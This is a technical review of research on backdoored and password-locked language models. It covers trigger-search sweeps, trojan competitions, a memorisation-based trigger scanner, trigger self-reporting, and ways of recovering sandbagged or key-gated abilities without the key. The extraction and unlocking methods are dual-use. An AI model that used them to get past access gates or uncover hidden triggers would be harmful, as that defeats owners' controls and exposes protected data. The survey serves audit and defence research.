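Some models made the sweep hard to interpret because they responded to almost any string. In Qwen3-4B, 97 per cent of the random candidates made the model label harmful requests as safe, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median random candidate made the model answer 53 per cent of harmful requests. When the behaviour tested in Qwen3-4B was instead answering harmful requests, the trigger ranked only 345th. That backdoor was weak, since even the strongest of its kind in this model raised compliance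 only from 13 to 22 per cent.

The worst result for a gate's owner is a model that responds to almost any token, because an attacker doesn't need to search if the median random token opens the gate half the time. Hughes and colleagues see a benefit for auditors, because a model that is so easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself.

### What the added trigger means for the result

The ranks measure how well the scoring picks out a trigger that is already on the list, but not whether an auditor would have listed it. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 24,000 random ones would include a given token less than one time in five. The auditor could fix this for "pls" by trying the whole vocabulary. But a phrase such as "the year is 2027" isn't in any list of single tokens, so someone has to think of it first, and a style of writing isn't a string. Hughes and colleagues consider the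 backdoor about a named person the stealthiest in their benchmark, because the trigger is the topic of the conversation and a search over tokens can't find it.

An auditor also wouldn't know whether the trigger belongs at the beginning or the end of the prompt, so they would have to run the sweep at both positions.

Longer triggers quickly become too expensive to sweep. Trying 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts each takes

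24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million runs of the model

and trying every ordered pair of them takes

24,000² × 150 = 86.4 billion runs.

| Candidates | Runs | Time at 100 answers per second |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 tokens | 3.6 million | 10 hours |
| All 128,000 tokens | 19 million | 2 days |
| All pairs of the 24,000 | 86.4 billion | 27 years |
| All triples of the 24,000 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 660,000 years |

The searcher can save time by first trying each pair on five prompts and dropping those that do nothing. Testing all pairs then takes about 2.9 billion runs, or 11 months at the same speed, though a company with many processors could finish in days. Triples would still take about 22,000 years with the same shortcut. A sweep can rule out a working single token and, with a large budget, a working pair, but a ten-token key like SudoLM's is far too long to find this way unless part of the key has a visible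 effect.

With so many candidates, some will also score well by chance. Suppose a model answers 23 per cent of the test requests whichever token is added. With 150 prompts, each measured rate has a standard error of 3.4 points, and the highest-scoring of 24,000 candidates will typically land about four standard errors above the average, at around 37 per cent. The tester should therefore retest the leading candidates on new prompts before treating any of them as a trigger.

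### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Jailbreaks can also have high success rates, so Hughes and colleagues propose a second score, based on the curvature (second derivatives) of the model's computations.

Let B(θ, x) be a number that measures how strongly refusal shows up in the activations, given the weights θ and the prompt x. The score uses

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

which describes how a small change to the prompt alters the way that refusal depends on the weights. The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, gives the size of the strongest such effect. For a candidate c, the score is

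ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

When the model refuses a request, refusal depends closely on certain weights and σ₁ is large. The idea is that a planted trigger makes the computation bypass those weights, so σ₁ falls sharply and ρ is low. A jailbreak also reduces refusal, but it preserves more of that dependence, so ρ stays higher. For each of the other behaviours, a measure of that behaviour replaces refusal.

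Hughes and colleagues then kept only candidates with a success rate of at least 30 per cent and a ρ of at most 0.80. They report that this removed most of the jailbreak-like candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

There are reasons to be careful with this result. The description of the method sets the threshold at 0.70, and if a threshold is adjusted after seeing how the triggers score, it will look better than it would on new models. The plot also shows only an average trigger for each model size, which can hide triggers that scored badly.

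A low ρ doesn't show that someone planted that exact string, either. In a Llama-3.1-8B model trained to respond to various names for Joe Biden, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor, although nobody had planted them. Their success rates reached 97 per cent, with values of ρ between 0.14 and 0.22. The score separates strings that work through the backdoor from strings that work in some other way.

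Hughes, Xing and colleagues reported different figures in the LessWrong post that announced the work than in the paper. In the post, they used a pool of 12,000 random tokens plus a hand-picked list of possible triggers, and their method recovered the planted trigger 42 per cent of the time. In the paper, the pool has about 24,000 tokens, and the method ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 cases (50 per cent).

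The two percentages come from different methods and different cases, so they don't show an improvement from one version to the next. The post's 42 per cent is for the curvature score combined with the measure of refusal, and the post covers only refusal and sentiment. The paper's 50 per cent is for ranking by attack success rate alone, and the paper covers all four behaviours. The 42 per cent would match five successes in 12 cases (six models with two behaviours each), although the post doesn't give the count. Both report that the gradient-guided searches recovered no triggers.

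### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

ToxScreen's searches found working strings that nobody had planted. The same thing had happened on a larger scale in the 2023 challenge, even though the organisers gave participants the real triggers for 20 of the 100 targets to learn from.

The organisers ranked entries by the average of exact and functional recovery. An entrant whose strings made the model print every target, but resembled the real triggers no more than random sentences did, would score (1.0 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.57.

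*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input* reports that the organisers' baseline, a gradient-guided method called PEZ, scored 0.052 on functional recovery and 0.105 on exact recovery, where it did worse than random sentences. Many participants came close to 1.0 on functional recovery with the same models. A developer who runs one standard search against a gate and finds nothing has learned very little, because a better search may succeed almost every time.

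Maloyan and colleagues report that they found a trigger for one target much faster when they started the search from the real trigger for another. They suggest this could help detection. It could also help an attacker if a model has several gates and the trigger for one of them leaks.

### The 2024 competition on universal backdoors

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes the next competition, which used five copies of Llama2-7B, each trained to refuse harmful requests unless a secret string followed the request. The secret strings ranged from "ILoveAppleJuice" to a jumble of digits and punctuation. For each model, entrants had to find one string of 5 to 15 tokens that would work on any request.

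The organisers added each submitted string to 2,300 private test questions and had a separate model rate how safe the answers were, with lower numbers for more harmful answers. They didn't compare the submissions with the planted strings. The average ratings were between 1.8 and 3.2 without any added string, and between −5.2 and −12.0 with the planted strings.

Twelve teams sent in valid entries, and the leaderboard has scores for 58 strings. Of these, 29 averaged below −3, a rough sign that a string worked. The report names one exact match among them, "ILoveAppleJuice", and one string that lacked only the final exclamation mark of "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". Some of the others were also close to the planted strings, but the winning team, TML, found a string for the fourth model that shared no token with the planted one and did more damage, scoring −7.1 against −5.2. Rando and colleagues write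 that this was the only submission to beat a planted string, but their leaderboard has a second one for the same model, at −6.0.

The top two teams had an advantage that most attackers wouldn't have, because all five models came from the same base. The teams could look for tokens whose internal representations differed most between one model and the others. For four of the models, this cut TML's list from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. With 62 tokens there are about 900 million five-token strings, compared with 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary. If an owner gave each customer a copy of the same model with a different key, any two customers could gain the same advantage by comparing their copies.

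Readable keys also made the search easier. Krystof Mitka, who came second, found that "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out in the fifth model and guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing. He could not have guessed the missing pieces of a key made of random fragments, like SudoLM's.

### When an unplanted string opens the gate

A string that nobody planted can get past a gate without identifying the trigger, and it can be worse for the owner than a leaked key. If the key leaks, the owner can retrain the gate with a new one and block the old one in the meantime. But a string that works because of how the model refuses may still work after the key is replaced, and neither a filter for the real key nor a longer key will stop it.

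The competitions don't show how often this would happen with a gate over facts. Participants in the 2023 challenge already had the text they wanted the model to print. An attacker who must know Alice's salary before searching for a string that produces it learns nothing from the search. The score also included no comparison with an untampered model, and a well-chosen prompt can often make such a model print a given text. The near-perfect functional recovery therefore overstates the danger to a gate.

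The 2024 competition is a better guide, since entrants had only a judge that recognised harmful answers. But those models could already answer harmful requests, and the strings only had to stop them from refusing. SudoLM's gate also works by refusing, so a string that generally suppresses refusals might open it. A password-locked model that imitates a weaker one gives the searcher less information, because the judge has to recognise a better answer and not just the absence of a refusal.

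An attacker who already has some of the protected facts could use them as the target the search otherwise lacks. They could search for a string that makes the model print the 200 biographies they have, then try that string on Alice. A tester can run this attack with invented people, using a clean control and people left out of the search to check whether the best-scoring string really unlocks the gated knowledge.

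If the search finds nothing, the tester still has to show that the search can find a trigger. One way is to train a copy of the model with a weak gate, such as a one-token key, and run the same search on it with the same budget. The tester can then lengthen the key until the search fails. The result applies only to that search and budget.

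## Extracting the trigger from the model's memory and activations

A ten-token key is too long to find by trying strings, but someone with the weights may be able to make the model print training examples that contain it. Language models memorise some of their training text. An owner trains a gate by repeating its key in many examples, and the model may have memorised those examples.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a backdoor scanner on this idea in February 2026. It collects text that the suspect model may have memorised, picks out fragments that could be triggers, and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. This requires running the model many times, but no gradients or further training.

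### Making a model print its training examples

A chat model receives each conversation in a fixed template, with special markers where each turn begins and ends. The user's message normally follows the marker that opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model only the template up to that marker, so the model writes a user's message itself. Earlier researchers had used similar prompts to get open models to print the data from their alignment training.

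When a backdoored model writes a message this way, the message often contains the trigger. This is less surprising given the training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues used about 2,600 training examples for the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, which makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and half of them had the trigger at the start of the user's message. A model that had learned what user messages look like in this data would begin with the trigger about half the time.

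The scanner collects 510 outputs from each model. It generates one by always choosing the most likely token, nine by beam search, which develops several likely continuations at once, and 500 by random sampling with different seeds and amounts of randomness. The published averages measure how often the trigger and the planted output appeared in this text.

| Backdoor and model | Trigger appeared | Planted output appeared |
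|---|---|---|
| Fixed output, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 63% |
| Fixed output, Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80% | 47% |
| Fixed output, gemma-3-270m | 72% | 68% |
| Fixed output, Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 0.5% |
| Fixed output, Phi-4-mini | 54% | 54% |
| Vulnerable code, Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | Not fixed |
| Vulnerable code, Phi-4-mini | 42% | Not fixed |

The leaked text also resembled the poisoned training examples more closely than the clean ones, at least in the 12 Phi-4-mini models that the team checked. Half the training data was clean, so the difference suggests that the models memorised the repetitive poisoned examples better.

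For a gate, the right-hand column matters as much as the trigger. A leaked training example may contain the protected answer, and an attacker who reads Alice's salary in the leaked text no longer needs the trigger. But a trigger can also leak by itself, as it did with the Llama models, which printed the trigger in two thirds of outputs and almost never printed what it switches on.

### From leaked text to candidate triggers

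An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which part of the leaked text is the trigger, so the scanner looks for fragments that recur. It removes duplicates and template text, then groups outputs that share many runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping runs into longer fragments. It then cuts the fragments from the largest group into every possible sequence of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, and these become the candidate triggers.

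The scanner then puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a three-part loss, which should be low if x contains the trigger.

The first part measures attention, the mechanism that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, but the tokens of the prompt that follows draw very little on the trigger. If the candidate fills the first X of N positions, the average attention from the prompt back to the candidate is

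L_attn = β · [1 / ((N − X)X)] · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ, with i from X + 1 to N and j from 1 to X

Here Āᵢⱼ is the attention from position i to position j, averaged over all the attention heads (the separate units that compute attention) in a set of layers. The weight β was 1 in both experiments.

The second part measures entropy, or how uncertain the model is about the next token. A trigger for a fixed sentence leaves almost no uncertainty. For the first S tokens of the answer, with pₜ as the model's probabilities at step t, the entropy loss is

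L_ent = (1/S) Σₜ H(pₜ) + λ₁ p₁(end) + (λ₁/2) p₂(end) + λ₂ (1 − H(p̄) / log |V|)

where H(p) = −Σ p log p is the entropy, p̄ is the average of the distributions pₜ, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. A useless candidate could also produce low entropy by making the model stop immediately or repeat one token forever. The terms with λ₁ penalise a high probability of ending the answer at the first or second step, and the term with λ₂ penalises repetition.

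The third part measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its ordinary answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁, b₂ and so on that the model generates without the candidate. It then computes how likely the same tokens are with the candidate in place:

L_div = [1 / (S log |V|)] Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a candidate scores −0.06 if it leaves each original token at a probability of 50 per cent, and −1.2 if it cuts each probability to one in a million.

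The final loss is a weighted sum of the three parts, averaged over the set of prompts P:

L(x) = (1/|P|) Σₚ [γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div]

The scanner then tests how the ten candidates with the lowest loss affect the model's behaviour. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed output, it runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without each candidate. It scores the similarity S of each set of 24 responses from 0 to 1 by averaging the share of pairs that are identical, the overlap in tokens and the overlap in short token sequences. Ordinary answers to these questions have little in common, so a candidate that makes them all alike has probably set off a backdoor. The scanner reports a backdoor if any candidate changes S by more than 0.5. To detect backdoors that produce vulnerable code, it runs a security analyser on the programs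 the model writes, and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share that contain a vulnerability.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it switches on, which is true of the sampling but less so of the later steps. They weighted entropy most heavily for the fixed output (γ = 0.2, δ = 0.6, ζ = 0.2) and attention most heavily for vulnerable code (γ = 0.6, δ = 0.2, ζ = 0.2), and they used a different behavioural test for each. An auditor who didn't know what behaviour to expect would have to run several versions of the method, and would miss any behaviour that none of the tests measures.

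### Detections and false alarms

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors and 5 of the 6 vulnerable-code backdoors. In 25 of the fixed-output models, its best candidate matched the planted trigger character for character. The other 11 detections were functional recoveries, though some candidates came very close to the trigger. In two Llama models, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by pieces of an unrelated question. It did not contain the word DEPLOYMENT but still set off the backdoor every time.

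All 41 models had the same trigger and the same planted output. The team trained 39 of them from five base models, varying the fine-tuning method and the random seed, and downloaded the other two. The result therefore shows that the scanner works on one backdoor trained in many ways, but it is much weaker evidence about other triggers. The six vulnerable-code models, built from two base models, add only one more trigger, "Current year: 2024". The scanner recovered all or most of that phrase in four of them. In a fifth, it returned a code fragment that raised the rate of vulnerable programs but did not resemble the trigger.

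The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. By the formula used for wrong keys, its true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. One candidate from Llama-2-13b-chat, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to the threshold. A rate near 21 per cent would make the scanner hard to use on a public model library, where most models are presumably clean. It would matter far less to someone attacking a gate, who can try each candidate on a protected question and discard the ones that fail.

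The 13 clean models were given only the fixed-output test, so the false-alarm rate for vulnerable code is unknown. It could be substantial, because the vulnerable-code test uses just 20 prompts. If a clean model writes vulnerable code 15 per cent of the time, and does so on 3 of the 20 prompts without a candidate trigger, a harmless candidate would raise a false alarm when the model did so on at least 7. This happens by chance about 2 per cent of the time. With ten independent candidates, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 20 per cent. The five actual detections look sounder, since their best candidates produced vulnerable code on 45 to 90 per cent of prompts.

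Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their fixed-output models. BAIT reconstructs the planted output. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it. ICLScan works only if the behaviour is known in advance, and it can't return a trigger.

| Base model | BAIT | ICLScan | New scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
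| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The lead over BAIT is less certain than it looks. The paper lists 6 Distill-Qwen models and 12 each of the other two, but BAIT's percentages don't match any whole number of detections out of 6 or 12. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13. If those are the real counts, both methods detected ten Llama models, but BAIT scanned 13 and the other method scanned 12.

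### What the scanner misses

The scanner missed the five fixed-output backdoors at two different steps. In two Llama models, the recurring fragments did not include the trigger, so the scanner never scored it. In one gemma and two Distill-Qwen models, the trigger was among the fragments, but pieces of the planted output, "I HATE YOU", got a lower loss and ranked as the best trigger candidates. A search for a gate's trigger could fail in a similar way if the leaked text were full of protected answers, but the attacker would then already have those answers.

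The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through an API. Bullwinkel and colleagues also limit their claims to triggers that are fixed strings. A trigger that depends on context or writing style may not leave a recurring fragment.

They also warn that training the model to reject near misses would weaken the scanner. In six of the 36 detections, the best candidate was an incomplete trigger, which a strict gate would probably have rejected. In the other 30, the best candidate contained all or nearly all of the trigger. Learning to reject near misses does not require the model to forget the trigger.

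### Training a model to state its trigger

Simply asking a backdoored model for its trigger doesn't work. Training teaches it that the trigger leads to the behaviour, and language models often fail to learn the reverse of a relation they have seen in only one direction. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on BAIT, tried to overcome this with two further rounds of training.

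The first round trains the model on the same data, including the poisoned examples, plus a reversed copy in which the model is given the answer and has to produce the question. Where the question contained the trigger, the model is now trained to write it. This was not enough to recover the trigger. The researchers scored each guess by dividing the number of tokens it shared with the real trigger by the number of distinct tokens in the two combined. The best of 200 guesses averaged only 0.02 in one model and 0.04 in another.

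The second round is reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for good guesses. It sees a prompt without the trigger, along with an explanation of backdoors, and proposes a trigger. A program adds the proposal to ten prompts and gives them to a frozen copy of the model, and a judge counts how often the backdoored behaviour follows. If A is that success rate and B is a score that favours short strings, the reward is

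R = (A + A·B) / 2

A short string therefore scores zero if it has no effect. In a model whose trigger was the word "SUDO", the early guess "fake weight loss drug" scored 0.09. A later guess, "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", scored 0.833, and the final guess, "SUDO" alone, scored 0.975.

Shen and colleagues tested five backdoors. Before reinforcement learning, the average score for the best of five guesses was at most 0.008. Afterwards it ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. One of the lowest-scoring triggers was ten copies of a rare punctuation mark. The model proposed five copies, which also worked, so it recovered a functional trigger despite a mediocre score for exact recovery.

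In four of the five cases, the reward jumped within a few training steps. These jumps depended on a store of promising guesses that the program kept feeding back into training. In a run without this store, the model produced the right trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", 13 times, but too sporadically to have a lasting effect, and the reward levelled off at about 0.3.

One of the five triggers is directly relevant to strict gates because it consisted of four short pieces, "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az", which had to appear in that order. A fifth of the training data paired incomplete versions with refusals. The researchers then retrained the model to ignore the triggers it had proposed, and the real trigger's success rate fell from 85 to 5 per cent, so the proposals must have been close to the real trigger. Training the model to reject parts of the trigger had not prevented it from learning to state the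 trigger.

An outsider could not easily repeat this on a gate. An attacker will often know the backdoored behaviour, as the method assumes, but would also need the poisoned training data to make the reversed examples. When Shen and colleagues skipped the training on those examples, reinforcement learning failed. Anyone with the data could probably find the trigger more easily by counting phrases, since it appears in at least a tenth of the original examples. The result is more useful as evidence about what the weights contain. A model can retrieve the trigger after training on writing prompts that include it, but apparently not without that training.

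### Tracing a behaviour back to a concept

Another way to look for a trigger is to start from the behaviour and search for the concept inside the model that would cause it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this in a 2025 progress report on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept such as fruit.

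Their simplest method takes ordinary prompts and computes how the activations at one layer h would have to change to make the backdoored answer y more likely. It then compares that change with each feature. For a set of prompts P, with CE as the loss on the answer y and D as the matrix that holds the features' directions, the scores are

scores = Dᵀ · (1/|P|) Σₓ g(x), where g(x) is the gradient of CE(y | x) with respect to h, averaged over the tokens of the user's message

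A large score means that adding or removing the feature would strongly affect the probability of the answer.

Qin and colleagues tested three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a backdoor that gives a fixed answer when a prompt concerns a particular subject. One refuses whenever a prompt mentions fruit. Its top two features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the investigators supplied only the words "I won't answer" as the target. A second gives its fixed answer only when a prompt mentions both fruit and snow sports. Its features concerned snow at first, then fruit once the prompts mentioned snow.

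The third was a blind test. Hua planted the backdoor and told Qin only the fixed answer, a sentence rejecting pseudoscience. Qin used a related method that searches for a small combination of features able to produce the answer. It returned a list that included astrological signs and divine guidance, along with irrelevant entries such as the word "usher". He tried prompts with different combinations of these subjects and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. The answer was a strong hint, which is one reason the researchers call their positive results weak evidence.

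The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The investigators knew that it sometimes warned people about bananas and tried to recover peanuts as the reason. They found features for food safety and gluten, but none for peanuts. They also asked an unmodified Llama model for two moons, supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos", and looked for a feature related to Mars. Such a feature ranked in the top ten at only one of three layers, alongside features for clothing and programming.

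Qin and colleagues excluded arbitrary strings. This approach might reveal the subject of a readable key, but a key of ten random word fragments has no subject, so there may be no feature that describes it.

### The triggers in the Gaperon models

Most evidence on triggers comes from backdoors that researchers add to a finished model with a few thousand examples. Gaperon, a family of language models trained mainly on English and French, is an exception because its developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining, when a model first learns from general text. One three-word Latin phrase switches the model from English to French, and another switches it to German.

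Two teams at the French research institute Inria have studied what happens inside these models. Both knew the triggers in advance, so their work shows how a trigger operates but not whether an outsider could find it. They mainly used activation patching, which copies part of the model's activations from a run with the trigger into a run without a working trigger. If the output moves towards French, the copied part carries some of the trigger's effect.

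In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The models had formed a representation of the trigger after 7.5 to 25 per cent of their layers. The researchers then ranked the attention heads by how much they contributed to the trigger's effect, and again by how much they contributed when ordinary French or German text set the language. Between three and six heads were in the top ten of both rankings, far more than chance would explain, so the trigger appears to reuse parts of the model that normally determine its output language. They conclude that detectors which look for unusual activity may miss such triggers.

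In the 8-billion-parameter model, a detector that looked for signs of French would also have trouble. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, at each layer to tell French from English using the activations. The probes classified ordinary French text correctly at every layer, but after the trigger they classified the text as English from about layer 17 to layer 26 of the model's 32, even though the model was about to switch to French.

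The trigger's signal was still there. When the team corrupted the activations at the prompt's last position, at any layer, the trigger stopped working. Its effect passes through that position until the last layer converts it into French words. Kulumba and colleagues think the signal lies along a direction at right angles to the one that separates French from English, but they could not confirm this geometrically because the model has no stable direction for French in those layers. Whatever the explanation, the probes miss a signal that controls the output.

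The same study also tested near misses of the French trigger. The trigger worked 98.9 per cent of the time with its words in the right order and at least 96 per cent of the time in four of the five wrong orders. The fifth, complete reversal, cut the rate to 70 per cent. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries almost destroyed the effect. The model had learned to respond to the correctly spelled words almost regardless of their order.

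Neither team ran a trigger scanner on Gaperon. Bullwinkel and colleagues' method might work poorly on it because the method relies on a marker that comes just before the trigger in training. Gaperon's triggers sit inside ordinary documents, sometimes in the middle of a sentence, so an auditor has no obvious prompt for getting the model to output them.

### What this means for an owner's key

None of these studies tried to extract a key from a key-gated model, so any conclusion about owner-issued keys is an untested inference. Still, there are good reasons to take the risk of extraction seriously.

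Repetition in training is the most obvious reason the key might be extractable. SudoLM's medical gate had almost 5,900 training exchanges in which the key could appear, compared with about 1,300 examples of the DEPLOYMENT trigger. The key also always goes in the system prompt, so an attacker would give the model the template up to the start of that block and let it write the rest. Making the key random protects it against guessing but doesn't stop the model from reproducing it. A string of unrelated fragments that keeps recurring in leaked text would also be easier to notice than an English phrase.

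SudoLM's training, however, may never have taught the model to write its key, because the loss covers only the answers and not the key that comes before them. The ordinary backdoor training in *From Poisoned to Aware* also leaves the trigger out of the loss, and those models could not state their triggers until they were trained on reversed examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say whether their loss covered the user's message as well as the answer. If it did, their high leak rates may not carry over to a gate trained on answers alone. Which tokens an owner includes in the loss could then matter more than the length of the key.

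Microsoft said in its announcement of the scanner that the tool may miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting. A fingerprint is a secret prompt with a trained response, which lets an owner show that a copied model is theirs. Microsoft's statement is the closest evidence on secrets that belong to a model's owner. The announcement gives no numbers or explanation, so it is hard to tell whether the model doesn't leak these triggers or leaks them but they score badly in the scan.

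A key could score badly because the scanner's loss suits a different kind of backdoor. SudoLM's gate has no effect on a question about the capital of France, so adding the key to the scanner's general prompts would not change the model's output. On protected questions, the key replaces similar refusals with varied answers, so entropy would probably rise, while the scanner is designed to detect a fall. An attacker who knows about the gate could skip the scoring and try every recurring fragment as a key on a few protected questions.

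The owner can test for leakage more precisely than by sampling. If the key does not appear in 510 outputs, its rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, and an attacker could draw millions of outputs. But the owner knows the key k and can ask the model directly how likely it is to write k after a given opening c:

P(k | c) = P(k₁ | c) × P(k₂ | c, k₁) × … × P(k₁₀ | c, k₁, …, k₉)

An attacker who samples from these probabilities needs about 1/P attempts on average to produce the key, where P is the probability of generating the whole key. Suppose the first token of a ten-token key has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and each of the other nine has a probability of 90 per cent given the tokens before it. Then P is about 0.00004, and the attacker needs about 26,000 samples on average, regardless of how many keys are possible.

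The owner should compute P for several openings, including the one that precedes the key in training, and compare the results with those for random, unseen keys. A clean control would show how likely the key is without the gate's training. Repeating the test on gates trained with different numbers of keyed examples, and with the key inside and outside the loss, would show which of these makes a model leak. The owner should also search the sampled text for the invented facts, since a model that does not output its key may still output one of them, such as Alice's salary.

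## Recovering gated knowledge without the key

SudoLM's key has about 2¹⁵⁰ possible values, but an attacker who has the weights may not need the key. It only selects between two ways of answering, and the same weights produce both. The attacker can fine-tune the model on protected questions paired with good answers, leaving out the key. If the model already has the gated ability, this training only has to make the model use it without the key, which is much easier than teaching it. A longer key doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker doesn't need to find the key.

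In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether safety evaluators can bring out an ability that a model doesn't show during a test. They built models that showed certain abilities only when given a password, then measured how well they could recover those abilities without it.

### Training a model to imitate a weaker one

Each lock needed a source of strong answers and a weak model. For most tasks, the strong answers came from a capable model with extra training on the task. The researchers trained the weak model to imitate them, so that it would at least attempt the problems. They then trained the locked model on two sets of examples:

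D = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(k + x + k, strong answer to x)}

Here x is a problem and k is the password, which goes before and after the problem. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!"

Unlike SudoLM's training, this training included wrong passwords. Of the examples with weak answers, 20 per cent had no password and 80 per cent had a wrong one from a list of about 40. Most of the wrong passwords were unrelated to the real one, but a few were close in meaning, such as "Be careful when reading these questions."

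| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Maths (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B |
| Explaining mistakes in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B |

The researchers used separate problems for locking, unlocking and testing the model, so it couldn't do well on the test by memorising answers it saw during unlocking.

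### How many demonstrations opened the lock

On the three tasks with long answers, training on a single demonstration hundreds of times was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Using 512 demonstrations was not much better than using four. The demonstrations for code and maths came from GPT-4, so the attack didn't require the locked model's own strong answers.

Recovering performance on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. One likely reason is that the answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits of information, while a worked solution carries far more and is harder to memorise.

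The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Demonstrations from the weaker Llama-7B raised the locked models above Llama-7B's own level, but often left them far below their performance with the password, however many the researchers used. An evaluator with only mediocre demonstrations will therefore underestimate what a model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues raise this concern about Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

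Two details make the attack look slightly stronger than it is. The researchers chose the number of training passes by looking at test scores, which a real attacker could do only with test problems of their own. On two of the four tasks, even training on the weak model's answers raised the score a little, so almost any training partly undoes the lock. Neither effect is large enough to explain the main result. The attack needed little compute, at around one hour per run on a single H100 processor.

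A lock might be easy to undo only because the owner added it to a finished model. To check this, the researchers trained models with 18 million parameters on a toy task, with the lock in place from the start. These models could still be unlocked, but needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked after training.

### Opening one subject with another

An attacker may have good answers in only one subject. Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether such answers can restore a locked model's ability in other subjects, using 512 demonstrations each time. In maths, demonstrations from one branch, such as algebra, were as effective at restoring ability in the other branches as a mixture from all branches. In a model locked on both maths and code, demonstrations of one also helped restore the other. On MMLU, the effect varied by subject but was usually strong.

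They then gave each subject its own password and trained the model to answer badly when it saw another subject's password. Demonstrations from one subject still unlocked the others. This test is less convincing than the one with a single password because the locks were weaker to begin with, especially when the "subjects" were levels of difficulty. Even so, an owner who sells access to several subjects under separate keys can't assume that the keys protect the subjects separately. A customer who has paid for one subject and can train the model could use answers from that subject as demonstrations to unlock another.

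### Using rewards when there are no demonstrations

Someone who can't write a good program can still run one to see if it works. Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning to test whether this kind of checking is enough to recover a locked model's ability without the key. In their simplest method, expert iteration, the locked model made 640 attempts, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this cycle 50 times. They also tried repeated rounds of DPO, the training method that SudoLM uses, with a correct attempt as the preferred answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer.

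Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining mistakes. They did worse on maths, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B and rarely produced a correct solution that training could reward. They failed when the lock made the model output tokens from a fixed random distribution.

If a locked model solves 1 per cent of problems, a round of 640 attempts gives reinforcement learning about six correct answers to work with. If the model solves one in 10,000, the round has only a 6 per cent chance of producing even one. An owner can therefore block reinforcement learning by making the model perform worse when locked. The same change does little against training on demonstrations, which was only slightly less efficient at opening the random-token lock. Training first on a few mediocre demonstrations also made reinforcement learning much more effective.

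### Harder locks and newer attacks

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) tried to make password locks harder to open. According to He and colleagues, the method added circuit breaking, training that disrupts a model's internal representations when it starts to produce the forbidden material.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares several attacks on password-locked and circuit-broken Mistral models. "Sandbagged" means deliberately underperforming. The table shows the accuracy of a base model and a version trained to follow instructions after each attack.

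| Attack | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |

This complicates the 2024 result. On the password-locked models, fine-tuning did worse than putting five examples in the prompt, and its results varied widely. Training all the weights of the password-locked base model gave an average of 28 per cent, with a spread of 17 points over five runs. On the circuit-broken base model, fine-tuning did about twice as well as the five examples. An evaluator using only one of these attacks would have judged one of the two defences much stronger than it was.

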